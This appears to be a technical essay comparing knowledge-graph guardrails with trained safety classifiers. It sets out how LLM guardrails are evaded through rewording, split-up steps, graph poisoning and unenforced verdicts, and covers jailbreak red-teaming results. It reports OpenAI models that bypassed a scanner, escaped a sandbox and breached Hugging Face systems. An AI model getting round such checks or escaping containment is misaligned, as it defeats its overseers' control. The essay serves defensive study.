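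Both researchers worked at data.world, which sells a product containing the check, and they tested one model on one benchmark. They acknowledge that the check treats two classes as disjoint unless the ontology makes one a subclass of the other, a closed-world assumption.

When Orzechowski and colleagues applied the eight published rules to their UniProt answers, the rules flagged 87.8% of wrong answers and 90.2% of right ones. This is probably mostly because the rules were written for a different task. Two of them flag queries that return an identifier instead of a readable name, which makes sense for an insurance manager, but the UniProt test asked for identifiers. The other six rules flagged 34.8% of wrong answers and 22.1% of right ones. Their flags were correct 22.3% of the time, which is 6.9 points better than chance and also better than the curated ontology's full set of checks.

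The evidence also conflicts for *SPARQL-LLM*, a system that checks queries against a graph's schema. *SPARQL-LLM* (2025) reports that performance declined when its developers removed the validation step, but on the UniProt answers, the validator's flags were correct slightly less often than random flags.

The difference between the agents explains part of the disagreement. GPT-4 wrote each query in one attempt, without seeing any results, and often reversed a relation or skipped a step, mistakes that domain and range rules can detect. The 2026 agents could run a query, see that it returned nothing and try again. A check is also more useful when there are more errors to find. In a smaller test by Orzechowski and colleagues, Sonnet correctly answered only about 12% of the questions, which were written by people. On the UniProt questions in that test, the curated check's flags were correct 8.7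 percentage points more often than random ones, with an interval from 1.9 to 15.5. On the Rhea questions, they were no better than random.

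## How these guardrails can be reasoned around

The wrong answers in the UniProt study passed the check by accident. A person who wants a forbidden result can look for gaps on purpose, and so can an agent that keeps trying after a refusal. The gaps occur at five stages:

| Stage | What goes wrong | In the drug example | Designs most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | The software translates the text or tool call wrongly | It fails to link "the tablet we discussed" to Ardolin | Checks on free text, such as the medical check, R²-Guard and PL-Guard |
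| Coverage | The translation is right, but no rule or fact applies | The graph has no entry for Calutene | Lists of prohibitions, and checks that skip unknown claims, such as FAITH |
| Composition | Each step passes, but the steps together do harm | Two assistants order Ardolin and Besperin before either drug appears in the patient's record | Checks that examine one answer or one call at a time |
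| Integrity | The graph itself is wrong | Someone deletes the triple about zorinates and lumates | Graphs that the public can edit or that software builds from web pages |
| Enforcement | The verdict is right, but nothing acts on it | The model reads the warning and recommends Ardolin anyway | Advisory guardrails, such as KG-DF and PL-Guard |

### Translating an answer into logic

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a guardrail that clearly separates grounding from reasoning. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that a chatbot's answers follow a business's rules. An, Bayless and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at AWS, explain the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

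Before deployment, language models turn a policy document into a set of variables and logical rules, *M*, which experts can then correct. When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into premises, *P*, and a conclusion, *C*. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical and arithmetic statements can all be true at once, then compares them with the rules. The main verdicts are:

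- "valid" if *M* and *P* together imply *C*
- "invalid" if *M* and *P* together imply that *C* is false
- "satisfiable" if *C* could be true or false
- "impossible" if *P* contradicts *M*

One of their examples is a park that charges $50, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, and anyone with a discount pays a $10 processing fee. Visitors can cover part of the price with credits, which are worth $1 each but cost $0.60, in blocks of five. Using credits reduces the senior discount to 25%. A 10% tax applies at the end. A senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit in the low season, and the chatbot says no. The two ways of paying work out as follows:

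Without credits: (37.50 × 0.60 + 10) × 1.10 = $35.75

With 15 credits: (37.50 × 0.75 + 10 − 15 + 9) × 1.10 = $35.34

The senior can therefore afford the visit, but only with credits. The solver returned "satisfiable" and produced a case of each kind. Two Claude models judged the same answer valid.

The arithmetic is only useful if the translation is right, so three language models translate each exchange independently. Two translations can be worded differently and mean the same thing, so the solver compares their meanings. Each claim's confidence score is the share of the three translations that imply it. By default, all three must agree, or the verdict is "translation ambiguous". *SymDiag* (2026) uses a similar comparison to diagnose errors in a model's reasoning. Its system translates each step in two ways, and a large disagreement suggests that the error is in the translation and not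 the reasoning.

### What 99% soundness means

An and colleagues tested the check on 563 questions and answers about policy documents, three times each, for 1,689 decisions. The answer was correct in 1,131 of these and incorrect in 558. Nobody had corrected the automatically extracted rules.

| Method | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 28.0% | 4.8% | 98.4% |
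| Two of three translations agree | 16.9% | 2.5% | 99.2% |
| All three translations agree | 14.9% | 1.8% | 99.4% |
| Three LLM judges, all agreeing | 32.4% | 5.4% | 98.2% |

Soundness here is 1 minus the share of decisions that were wrong approvals. With three translations, the check wrongly approved 10 answers in 1,689 decisions, so its soundness was 99.4%. A check that approved nothing would score 100%, which is why An and colleagues also report how many correct answers it approved. The 1.8% figure is more informative for someone worried about deliberate evasion, because it is a share of only the answers that should have failed. The check approved 179 answers in all, so about one approval in 18 was wrong.

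The comparison with the LLM judges suggests that much of the reliability comes from requiring several translations to agree. With a single translation, the logical check did about as well as three judges who had to agree, with slightly fewer wrong approvals and slightly fewer correct ones. Requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but also cut correct approvals from 317 to 169.

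In a small test on an airline's refund policy, several hours of corrections by human reviewers reduced wrong approvals from 2 to 0 and raised the number of correct answers approved from 11 to 20 of 44. The reviewers had used some of the 62 test cases while making the corrections, but about a third were new.

### A proof about the translation

The solver proves that the conclusion *C* follows from the policy model *M* and the premises *P*. It cannot prove that *P* and *C* accurately represent what the user and the chatbot wrote, or that *M* accurately represents the policy document, because English has no exact logical form to compare them with. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* makes the same distinction, stating that the translation into logic "may contain errors" and that the verdict is reliable only if the translation is correct.

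Suppose a company grants parental leave to full-time employees who have worked there for more than 12 months. A full-time employee writes that she has been there for 30 weeks, or about seven months, and the chatbot tells her she qualifies. The translation records her service as 30 months. The solver then correctly proves that a full-time employee with 30 months' service qualifies, even though this employee does not.

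Agreement among three translators makes such a slip less likely but does not rule it out. The models learned from similar text, and all three read the same sentence, so wording that misleads one may well mislead the others. The published test does not measure how often this happens under attack, because its wrong answers came from mechanical changes, such as deleting a condition or reversing a claim, and not from attempts to mislead the translators. AWS states in *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* that the product offers no protection against prompt injection, and tells customers to combine it with content filters.

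PL-Guard has a similar weakness, since rewording a request can push a score below the threshold while the rules stay the same. The best defence is to give the software less to interpret. For example, a form with a field for the employee's start date leaves little room for error. Where free text is unavoidable, a developer can treat disagreement between translations as a failed check, or show the user the translated claim in plain words before the software acts on it.

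### Requests that no rule covers

Even a perfect translation cannot help if the rules cannot represent the fact that matters. AWS gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the check might approve the statement. The check will probably list "fake doctor's note" as text it could not translate, and AWS advises customers to treat untranslated text as a warning. The ontology checks on UniProt had a similar gap because their rules covered the types in a query but not what the query counted.

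Developers can find some gaps before deployment. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a guardrail whose rules are written in Datalog, a simple logic language, and points out that software cannot recover a condition at run time if the policy's author left it out. It proposes checking that every relevant requirement in the written policy has at least one formal rule, then searching the rules for contradictions and for surprising conditions under which they allow an action. AWS produces a report that links each rule to the sentences it is based on and scores how much of the document the rules cover.

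Contradictions can also reveal missing exceptions. The airline's policy states early on that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and later lists exceptions, such as passengers the airline refused to let board. The automatic translation turned the general statement into a rule without exceptions. When a test question described a passenger the airline had turned away, the solver returned "impossible" and identified the two conflicting rules, so a person could fix them.

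These methods compare the rules with a document, so they cannot find a case that the document's writers never considered. The only general answer is to forbid whatever the rules do not permit, as in SecureGARD, whose agents completed far fewer tasks. That is impractical for open-ended prose, so a text guardrail has to pass unfamiliar content, refuse much of it, or send it to a person or another kind of check.

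### What repeated attempts do

Even a fairly reliable check can fail against someone who keeps trying. Take an invented guardrail that translates 95% of forbidden requests correctly and has a rule for 90% of them. It blocks a request only if both conditions hold. If they are independent, the share it blocks is

0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, or 85.5%.

This assumes that the graph is correct, that each request stands alone, and that software always enforces the verdict. If ten attempts are also independent of one another, the chance that at least one passes is

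1 − 0.855¹⁰ ≈ 0.79, or 79%.

Real attempts are seldom independent, and the error can go either way. Someone who sends the same words ten times to software that always gives the same verdict gains nothing after the first attempt, so the chance stays at 14.5%. Someone who rewords one request ten times may get ten different translations, but coverage depends on the request. If no rule covers it, the first attempt passes. If a rule does cover it, only a bad translation can help, and the overall chance is

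0.10 + 0.90 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 0.46, or 46%.

An attacker who learns from each refusal is more likely to succeed than the figure for independent attempts suggests. If translation accuracy falls by five percentage points with every attempt, from 95% on the first to 50% on the tenth, the chance that at least one attempt gets through rises to about 97%. Detailed explanations of refusals may help attackers as well as honest users trying to correct their mistakes.

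A developer can limit the number of attempts. If attempts are independent, suspending an account after three blocked requests lowers an attacker's chance of success from 79% to 37%. But this only works if false alarms are rare. At its strictest setting, Amazon's check withheld approval from 85% of correct answers, so suspending users after three withheld approvals would shut out nearly everyone.

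Systems that rewrite a failed answer and check it again also make repeated attempts to pass the check, even with no attacker. An and colleagues had a language model revise answers using the solver's feedback, and on real company policies the share of approved answers rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds. Some of those approved answers could be wrong ones that passed only after being reworded. In a separate test, they included 14 questions that the source documents could not answer and allowed up to ten revisions. The logical check approved an answer to one of these questions, the panel of three LLM judges approved answers to nine, and three other methods approved answers to all 14.

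### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Suppose a company lets an agent issue refunds of up to $100 without a manager's approval. Ten refunds of $90 to the same customer would each pass this rule, and the customer would receive $900. A limit on the running total would stop this, but the software would then have to track each customer's refunds across sessions and agents.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) presents a guardrail that keeps such a history. It checks each proposed tool call against a reviewed policy, trusted information about the current state and a record of earlier actions. Its procedure for admitting calls is verified in Lean, a proof language. The guarantee depends on the written specification and the trusted inputs, so a policy that limits only single refunds would still allow all ten. CaMeL addresses another kind of composition by tracking values, so private data remains private after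 the agent copies it elsewhere.

Few of the requirements in the Carnegie Mellon study called for rules about sequences of actions. This may be because such rules are rarely needed, or because policy writers rarely think of them. Someone writing a refund policy, for example, tends to imagine a single refund rather than a series of them.

A capable agent could get around a guardrail without intending to. Planning means searching for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, so if the guardrail blocks the direct action but a series of permitted actions has the same effect, a better planner is more likely to find that series.

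Before deployment, developers could use an automatic planner to search for permitted sequences of actions that end in a forbidden state, then add rules to block them. An ontology that records each action's requirements and effects, as SecureGARD's does, contains the information the planner needs. The search can become very large, since an agent with 20 possible actions has 1.28 billion sequences of seven steps, although planning programs avoid trying them all. The search also misses routes that depend on side effects the ontology leaves out, and those effects are the most likely source of an unexpected route.

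### Agents that worked around a boundary

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 are evidence that current models will look for ways around guardrails, though neither tested a knowledge-graph guardrail. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes failures during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. A scanner and an approval system guarded some of the model's actions. In one case, the model told the user, and wrote in its own reasoning, that it was taking steps to get around the scanner. OpenAI concluded that a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to an outcome nobody would approve, and that a model working for a long time can learn an approval system's blind spots.

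In another task from the same trial, the model worked inside a sandbox, a restricted computing environment. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI had told the model to report its results only on an internal messaging channel. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted the results in a public code repository. Earlier models had failed to get out and given up on that part of the task, so the same sandbox had been adequate for a less capable or less persistent agent.

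The second incident happened in July, during internal cybersecurity tests in which the models ran with reduced safeguards and network controls were supposed to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These were tests of hacking ability, so the models' behaviour may not be typical of an office assistant. The models also got through controls by exploiting software flaws, whereas the refund agent never breaks a rule. A graph-based check runs on ordinary software, so it can have such flaws as well as gaps in its rules.

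After the failures with the long-running model, OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and began monitoring each agent's whole trajectory, meaning everything it does during a task. Such monitoring involves working out what outcome a series of actions is aimed at. A fixed rule can check part of this, such as whether refunds exceed a total. The rest requires judging the agent's purpose, which brings back the uncertain grounding that explicit rules were supposed to avoid.

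### Who can change the graph

Most research on corrupted graphs concerns question answering, and much of it studies GraphRAG, a technique in which language models build a graph from a collection of documents and then retrieve facts from it. Four studies give a sense of the risk:

- Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphRAG under Fire*, found that an older poisoning attack succeeded less often against a graph than against ordinary text retrieval, 57.6% of the time instead of 88.4% on one set of questions, but that an attack designed for graphs succeeded up to 98% of the time.
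- Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Safety*, found that adding a few false triples per question cut GCR's F1 score on WebQSP by 10%, and that of its predecessor RoG by 46%.
- Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, cut the accuracy of answers from 95% to 50% by changing fewer than 0.05% of the words in the source text.
- Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KEPo*, found that turning text into a graph reduced the success of conventional poisoning by up to 80%, but that poisoning made for graphs still worked.

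Graphs resist crude poisoning partly because an isolated false statement has few links to the rest of the graph, so the software is less likely to retrieve it. Designers should not rely on this for a guardrail, because a guardrail usually looks up one particular fact, and a false entry for that fact will affect the verdict however few links it has.

One defence is provenance, a record of where each fact came from, who added it and when. Liang and colleagues tested a simple version by labelling every passage with a trust score, 3 out of 5 for questionable sources and 5 out of 5 for clean ones. The success rate of poisoning fell from 89.2% to 45.7%. The test was favourable because the researchers already knew which passages were questionable. However, the language model was not forced to follow the labels. A guardrail could enforce them, for example by ignoring any safety-related fact that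 lacks an approved source. Requiring two sources would help only if they were independent, since an attacker can plant the same claim in several places.

Write permissions are a stronger defence, and how strict they need to be depends on what the graph lists. In a graph of prohibitions, deleting a triple opens a gap, while adding a false one mostly causes needless refusals. In a graph of permissions, adding a false triple is the dangerous change. Zhao and colleagues allowed their simulated attacker only to add triples, because many public graphs require extra permission for changes and deletions, and additions alone did considerable damage. Facts about whole classes need the tightest control. If zorinates and lumates each include ten drugs, deleting the single triple about the two classes removes protection for 100 drug pairs.

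The agent that a guardrail supervises should not have permission to edit the rules. SecureGARD freezes its general rules before deployment, and Amazon's product lets customers attach a fixed, numbered version of a policy. Customers can also attach the working draft, but then edits to it can affect live verdicts.

Freezing prevents tampering during use, but someone must still review changes before each release to make sure the frozen version is correct. Automatic screening of the source text is a poor substitute for that review. Liang and colleagues tried to detect poisoned passages by how predictable their wording was. The method did little better than chance on passages written by GPT-4o, and it could catch 80% of those written by a Llama model only by also flagging 60% of clean text. Wen and colleagues' edits would be even harder to spot because they changed only a few words in trusted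 documents and left the prose fluent.

Reviewing the graph is more practical than reviewing the text. Before an update takes effect, software can list every triple that would appear or disappear, rerun a fixed set of test cases and show a reviewer which verdicts would change. A small edit to a document may seem harmless, but a reviewer can easily notice a verdict changing from "block" to "allow" if the test set includes that case. The reviewer can then use provenance to find the edit responsible.

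Review also takes time, and a frozen medical graph will lack a drug interaction that doctors discovered last week. In a graph of prohibitions, a sensible compromise is to let authorised staff add a prohibition quickly but require a slower, two-person review to remove one. At worst, a hasty addition will then usually cause an unnecessary refusal.

Facts about the current case cannot be frozen, because they change as the agent works. SecureGARD limits what can enter its record of the case, which keeps out forged claims in emails. But if an attacker has already changed Dora's address in the company directory, the lookup will confirm the false address and the payroll file will go to the attacker.

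### When nothing enforces the verdict

The final stage is the simplest to fix, but many designs leave it vulnerable. KG-DF and PL-Guard, for example, rely on the protected model for the final answer. KG-DF worked best with an instruction to judge the request before answering, but a model that follows this instruction in a test may not follow it when a persuasive user argues against it.

AWS states that its proof-based checks run in "detect mode only", which means they return findings and leave it to the developer's application to act on them. A solver can prove that an answer breaks the refund policy, but the user will still see that answer unless the developer has written code to withhold it.

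That code also has to handle cases with no clear verdict. Amazon's check can report that a text is too complex, that its translations disagree or that it could not translate anything, and it may not evaluate a submission if part of it is not plain text. If the application withholds only answers marked "invalid", an attacker can succeed with a request that the check cannot process, without having to fool the solver. A binding guardrail should release an answer only after receiving the verdict it requires, and it should control every route to the action.

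People can also fail to act on a correct warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation, and the breach of Hugging Face followed in July. An automatic pause would have stopped the agents until someone had investigated, but it would also interrupt legitimate work whenever the alarm was false.

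## How they compare with trained classifiers

A trained classifier has no stored facts for an attacker to corrupt, but like a graph guardrail, it has to interpret text that an attacker may have written, and other software still has to act on its score. The evidence differs mainly in how hard people have tried to defeat each kind. Most tests of graph guardrails replayed fixed attacks or included no attacks, while Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its classifiers for thousands of hours.

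### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Its artificial training examples were based on a constitution, a set of written rules covering both permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the rules forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, and permit explanations of household products and school chemistry. Software varied the examples by translating them, rephrasing them and disguising them with known jailbreak techniques.

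Anthropic trained two classifiers on this material. One checks the user's input. The other estimates, after each token the model writes, whether the complete answer will be harmful, so the software can stop the answer partway through.

Anthropic invited 405 people to test a prototype by attacking it, a practice called red-teaming. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most questions in a field, and could earn up to $15,000 for one that worked on ten questions about weapons of mass destruction. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. Nine contained answers to more than six questions at that standard.

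Many of the successful attacks exploited the grading. Attackers reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or got very long answers that earned points for incidental detail. Anthropic traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site, which made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a second version from smaller classifiers, aimed only at chemical weapons. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks left out of its training data from 86% to less than 5%. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, with a larger increase for questions about chemistry, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The thousands of hours of human attacks were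 against the prototype, not the version with the low refusal rate.

### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of gap when they attacked the two-classifier design further. Some attacks scattered a request across harmless-looking material, so the input classifier never evaluated it as a whole. Others got the model to word its answer so that it looked harmless to the output classifier, which had no access to the question. Graph guardrails have similar problems with composition and grounding.

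These disguises also made the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and 32.3% with another. The variation worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It used 50% more compute than the earlier pair, so they put a classifier that needed less compute in front of it to decide which conversations needed a closer look. In the final system, a linear probe does this with almost no extra compute. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system combined the two scores for those conversations.

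In this table, a serious flaw is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Costs are relative to the two-classifier design.

| Design | Attempts | Serious flaws found | Share of traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
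| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The savings in compute are large and clear. The ranking by robustness is less certain because so few flaws were found. If attempts were independent, 198,000 of them would have turned up 3.7 flaws on average at the first design's rate, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. At the two-stage design's rate, that chance would have been 48%, so the final system may be no more robust than the one before it. The designs also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the rewards along the way.

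Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours of attacks. There is reason for caution about that result, because participants in the bounty programme had also failed to find an attack that made the two-stage system answer all eight questions. Experts working outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

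### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

Both papers are Anthropic's accounts of its own product. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is more independent. It reports that the institute's experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they had tested. These systems combined several defences, including safety training and monitoring models, so the results do not show how well classifiers work on their own.

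However, the effort needed had increased. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert got past the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. The second took more than 7 hours and required a new attack. An attacker with less skill would presumably need much longer, which would give a company time to notice the attempts and suspend the account.

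This progress was uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and safeguards were often much easier to bypass for requests outside biology. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack, and the AI Security Institute notes that they may be easier to exploit if they understand a language or encoding that their monitoring model does not. A small language model that maps text onto a knowledge graph would have the same weakness.

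In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Many defences that stopped older attacks also fail against attacks designed specifically for them. Nobody knows whether a skilled person would need minutes or weeks to defeat KG-DF, PL-Guard or SecureGARD, because their tests did not measure this.

### Guard models that read a policy

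Some guard models combine written rules with a classifier's learned judgement. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two such models, which receive the developer's policy along with the text to label. The developer can forbid something new by editing the policy, without retraining the model. The model still interprets each rule and determines whether it applies, whereas in a graph guardrail a program applies the rules after grounding.

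OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a test in which the model received several policies at once and scored a point only if it labelled a text correctly under all of them. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%. Because one error loses the point, a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would score only about 47% if its errors were independent. But an operator who needs all five labels would still get at least one wrong label on more than half of the texts. *SafePyramid* found a similar weakness when GPT-5.5 had to name every broken rule in a long policy.

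According to TechInformed, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on large labelled collections can still do better on some complex risks, and that a model that reasons through a policy may be too slow or expensive to run on every message. An operator could use the reasoning model for rules that change often and a trained classifier for risks that stay much the same.

The guard model writes out its reasoning, which a reviewer can read, but a model's written reasoning may leave out what actually led to its decision. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, a different model, has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and includes incriminating information less often. The evidence comes mostly from tests that instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so it does not show that guard models mislead reviewers. It is still a reason to treat a model's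 explanation as weaker evidence than a log of the rule and facts that a program used.

### Why published success rates cannot be ranked

None of the studies described so far tested a graph guardrail and a strong classifier against the same adaptive attack. The closest comparisons are between R²-Guard and Llama Guard, and between PL-Guard and an LLM judge. Kang and Li adapted an attack to R²-Guard but did not do the same for Llama Guard, and the PL-Guard test contained no jailbreaks.

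The published figures are not directly comparable because the tests differed. SecureGARD stopped all 477 prompt injections in one test, and OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections through its training. But SecureGARD faced a fixed set of planted messages, while Astra faced attacks from an automated red-teaming system. SecureGARD was also protecting GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model. If the attacks were swapped, SecureGARD could easily score lower than Astra.

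The choice of attacks affects the results even within one paper. Sharma and colleagues tested Anthropic's models with safety training but no classifiers. Jailbreaks succeeded about 14% of the time on a sample of prompts from the human red-teamers and 86% of the time on the automated set. The two sets covered different topics and used slightly different models, but the models are unlikely to have differed sixfold in safety.

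The reported failure rates also measure different things. Anthropic's final system had one serious flaw in 198,000 attempts, or 0.0005%, while KG-DF's attack success rates ranged from 0% to 6%. Those 198,000 attempts include every failed experiment by people developing an attack, whereas the KG-DF tests used a few established attack methods on about 100 requests. Anthropic also required an attack to succeed on several questions. One person needed 30 hours to find the flaw, which is more informative than the percentage.

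A fair comparison would test both guardrails with the same main model and the same harmless requests, at the same false-alarm rate. Attackers would get equal time and equal knowledge of each design. The test would need to include both topics the graph covers and topics it doesn't, since using only one kind would largely determine the result in advance.

### Comparison by property

Without such a test, we can still compare the two designs one property at a time. "Measured" means a test supports the entry, though often for only one system, and "argued" means the entry follows from how the guardrail works. The measured entries in a row usually come from different tests, so they do not show which design would perform better.

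| Property | Knowledge-graph guardrail | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar wording | Depends on grounding. R²-Guard flagged 98.7% of prompts with familiar disguises but only 37.5% to 58.1% of rewritten ones (measured) | Stopped over 95% of jailbreaks held out of training (measured), but people later found new disguises that worked (measured) |
| Unfamiliar topics | The policy for missing facts decides. With a sparser graph, the medical check's flags were less often right (measured) | May generalise to related topics (argued). Safeguards were often much weaker outside biology (measured, for whole systems) |
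| Changes of policy | Someone edits an entry and reruns the test cases (argued) | Developers revise the rules, generate new examples and retrain (argued) |
| Audit of a decision | A log can show the rule and facts used, but not that the grounding was right (argued) | A score does not identify a rule or fact (argued) |
| False alarms | The curated protein ontology flagged 16.8% of right answers (measured) | The final Anthropic system refused 0.05% of all traffic (measured) |
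| Cost | Lookups are cheap, but PL-Guard raised the time per prompt from 12.3 to 30.4 seconds (measured) | Added 23.7% to running costs in 2025, and the 2026 system cut costs sharply (measured) |
| Open-ended text | Misses whatever the triples or predicates leave out, such as a dose (argued) | Can judge a whole exchange, and reading question and answer together appeared to help (measured) |
| Actions with defined arguments | Fixed rules could enforce 74% of the requirements in three agent benchmarks (measured) | Can judge an action's apparent purpose but cannot guarantee that a rule holds (argued) |

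The false-alarm rates are the hardest to compare because they are shares of different things. The classifier's 0.05% is a share of all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons, and it includes requests that the system was right to refuse. A chemistry teacher would probably be refused far more often than the average user. The ontology's 16.8% is a share of correct answers to questions about proteins, the subject that the ontology describes. A graph of forbidden payments might also raise almost no false alarms in ordinary conversation.

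Graphs' advantage in changing policy is also less clear than the table suggests. Changing a triple takes seconds, but a new kind of prohibition may need new relations, new grounding instructions, and tests of how it interacts with existing rules. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers for a new constitution, which shows that classifiers can adapt, but they did not measure whether this was faster than revising a graph.

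The most useful contrast is between the last two rows. A payment has a recipient and an amount, and a program can compare both with stored limits. A classifier that is right about payments 99.9% of the time would be a poor substitute for that comparison. But there is no stored limit for deciding whether a story contains usable instructions for fraud, and nobody can list every harmful paragraph, so open-ended text calls for a guardrail that can generalise from examples.

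### Combining layers

An operator can combine the designs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several layers of protection against the misuse of Astra for hacking. OpenAI trains the model to refuse, runs classifiers on its conversations, and looks for abuse afterwards. Without the production safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI's fixed jailbreak prompts came from attacks on earlier models, according to the system card.

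One of the two main ways to combine a trained classifier with a graph check is to let either one block a request. An attack then has to get past both, but false alarms add up. If the classifier wrongly refuses 0.05% of harmless requests and the graph check refuses 2%, together they refuse at least 2%, so the operator gains little from the classifier's low false-alarm rate.

In the other arrangement, the first layer only selects what the second examines, as in Anthropic's two-stage system. PL-Guard adds about 18 seconds to each prompt, but if a fast classifier sent it only 5.5% of prompts, the average delay would be about one second. But an attack succeeds if it gets past either layer, since the rules are applied only to requests that the classifier passes on. Developers therefore set the first layer to flag far more than they intend to block.

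When either layer can block, the benefit depends on whether the layers make the same mistakes:

*P*(both miss) = *P*(classifier misses) × *P*(graph check misses, given that the classifier missed)

Suppose a classifier misses 5% of forbidden requests and a graph check misses 14.5%, as in the invented example of repeated attempts. If their errors are independent, both miss about 0.7% of forbidden requests. If half of the requests that fool the classifier also fool the graph check, that figure rises to 2.5%. If all of them do, it is 5% and the graph check adds nothing. Over ten independent attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success in these three cases would be 7%, 22% and 40%.

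The two layers are unlikely to err independently when both use language models to read the same text. Amazon's logical check gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If its three translations had erred independently, requiring them to agree would have cut the share of wrong answers approved from 4.8% with one translation to about 0.01%, which is less than one answer in 558. The actual number was 10. Some of those errors may have come from faults in the policy rules, which all three translations shared, and some questions were probably harder than others.

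Layers can differ more if they use different information. Cunningham and colleagues compared a linear probe, which reads the main model's internal activity, with separate classifiers, which read the text. On about 7,000 red-team conversations, the probe's scores agreed less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though the developers had trained all of them on similar examples. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the test data, which probably exaggerates the gains somewhat. Equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and classifier, so tuning does not explain the whole result.

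By the same reasoning, a graph check should add the most protection beyond a classifier when it does not interpret the attacker's prose, as when a payment tool accepts only payees from a verified list. Email wording that fools a classifier still cannot add an account to that list. The graph check will also make mistakes, for example if the list is out of date, but these should have little to do with the email's wording. No study has measured how far the errors of the two methods overlap.

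A classifier and a graph check can miss the same misuse even when they examine different inputs. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine individually permitted steps across sessions, accounts and tools. A classifier limited to one conversation and a graph check limited to one tool call would both miss such a plan. OpenAI has begun to give its monitoring more context from other conversations for users it considers high-risk. A graph could hold a record of actions, such as the total refunded to each customer, that both layers could use.

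More monitoring also interrupts more legitimate work. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may pause or stop harmless tasks, including long-running ones with no obvious connection to hacking. In ChatGPT and its coding tool, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

Finally, separate detectors can depend on the same enforcement code. The programming error in Anthropic's first test let text through after it had been correctly flagged. A second detector that relied on the same code would not have helped. For an agent that makes payments, the payment service can check the graph's verdict itself, so that a fault in the software that blocks the agent's text does not also release the money.
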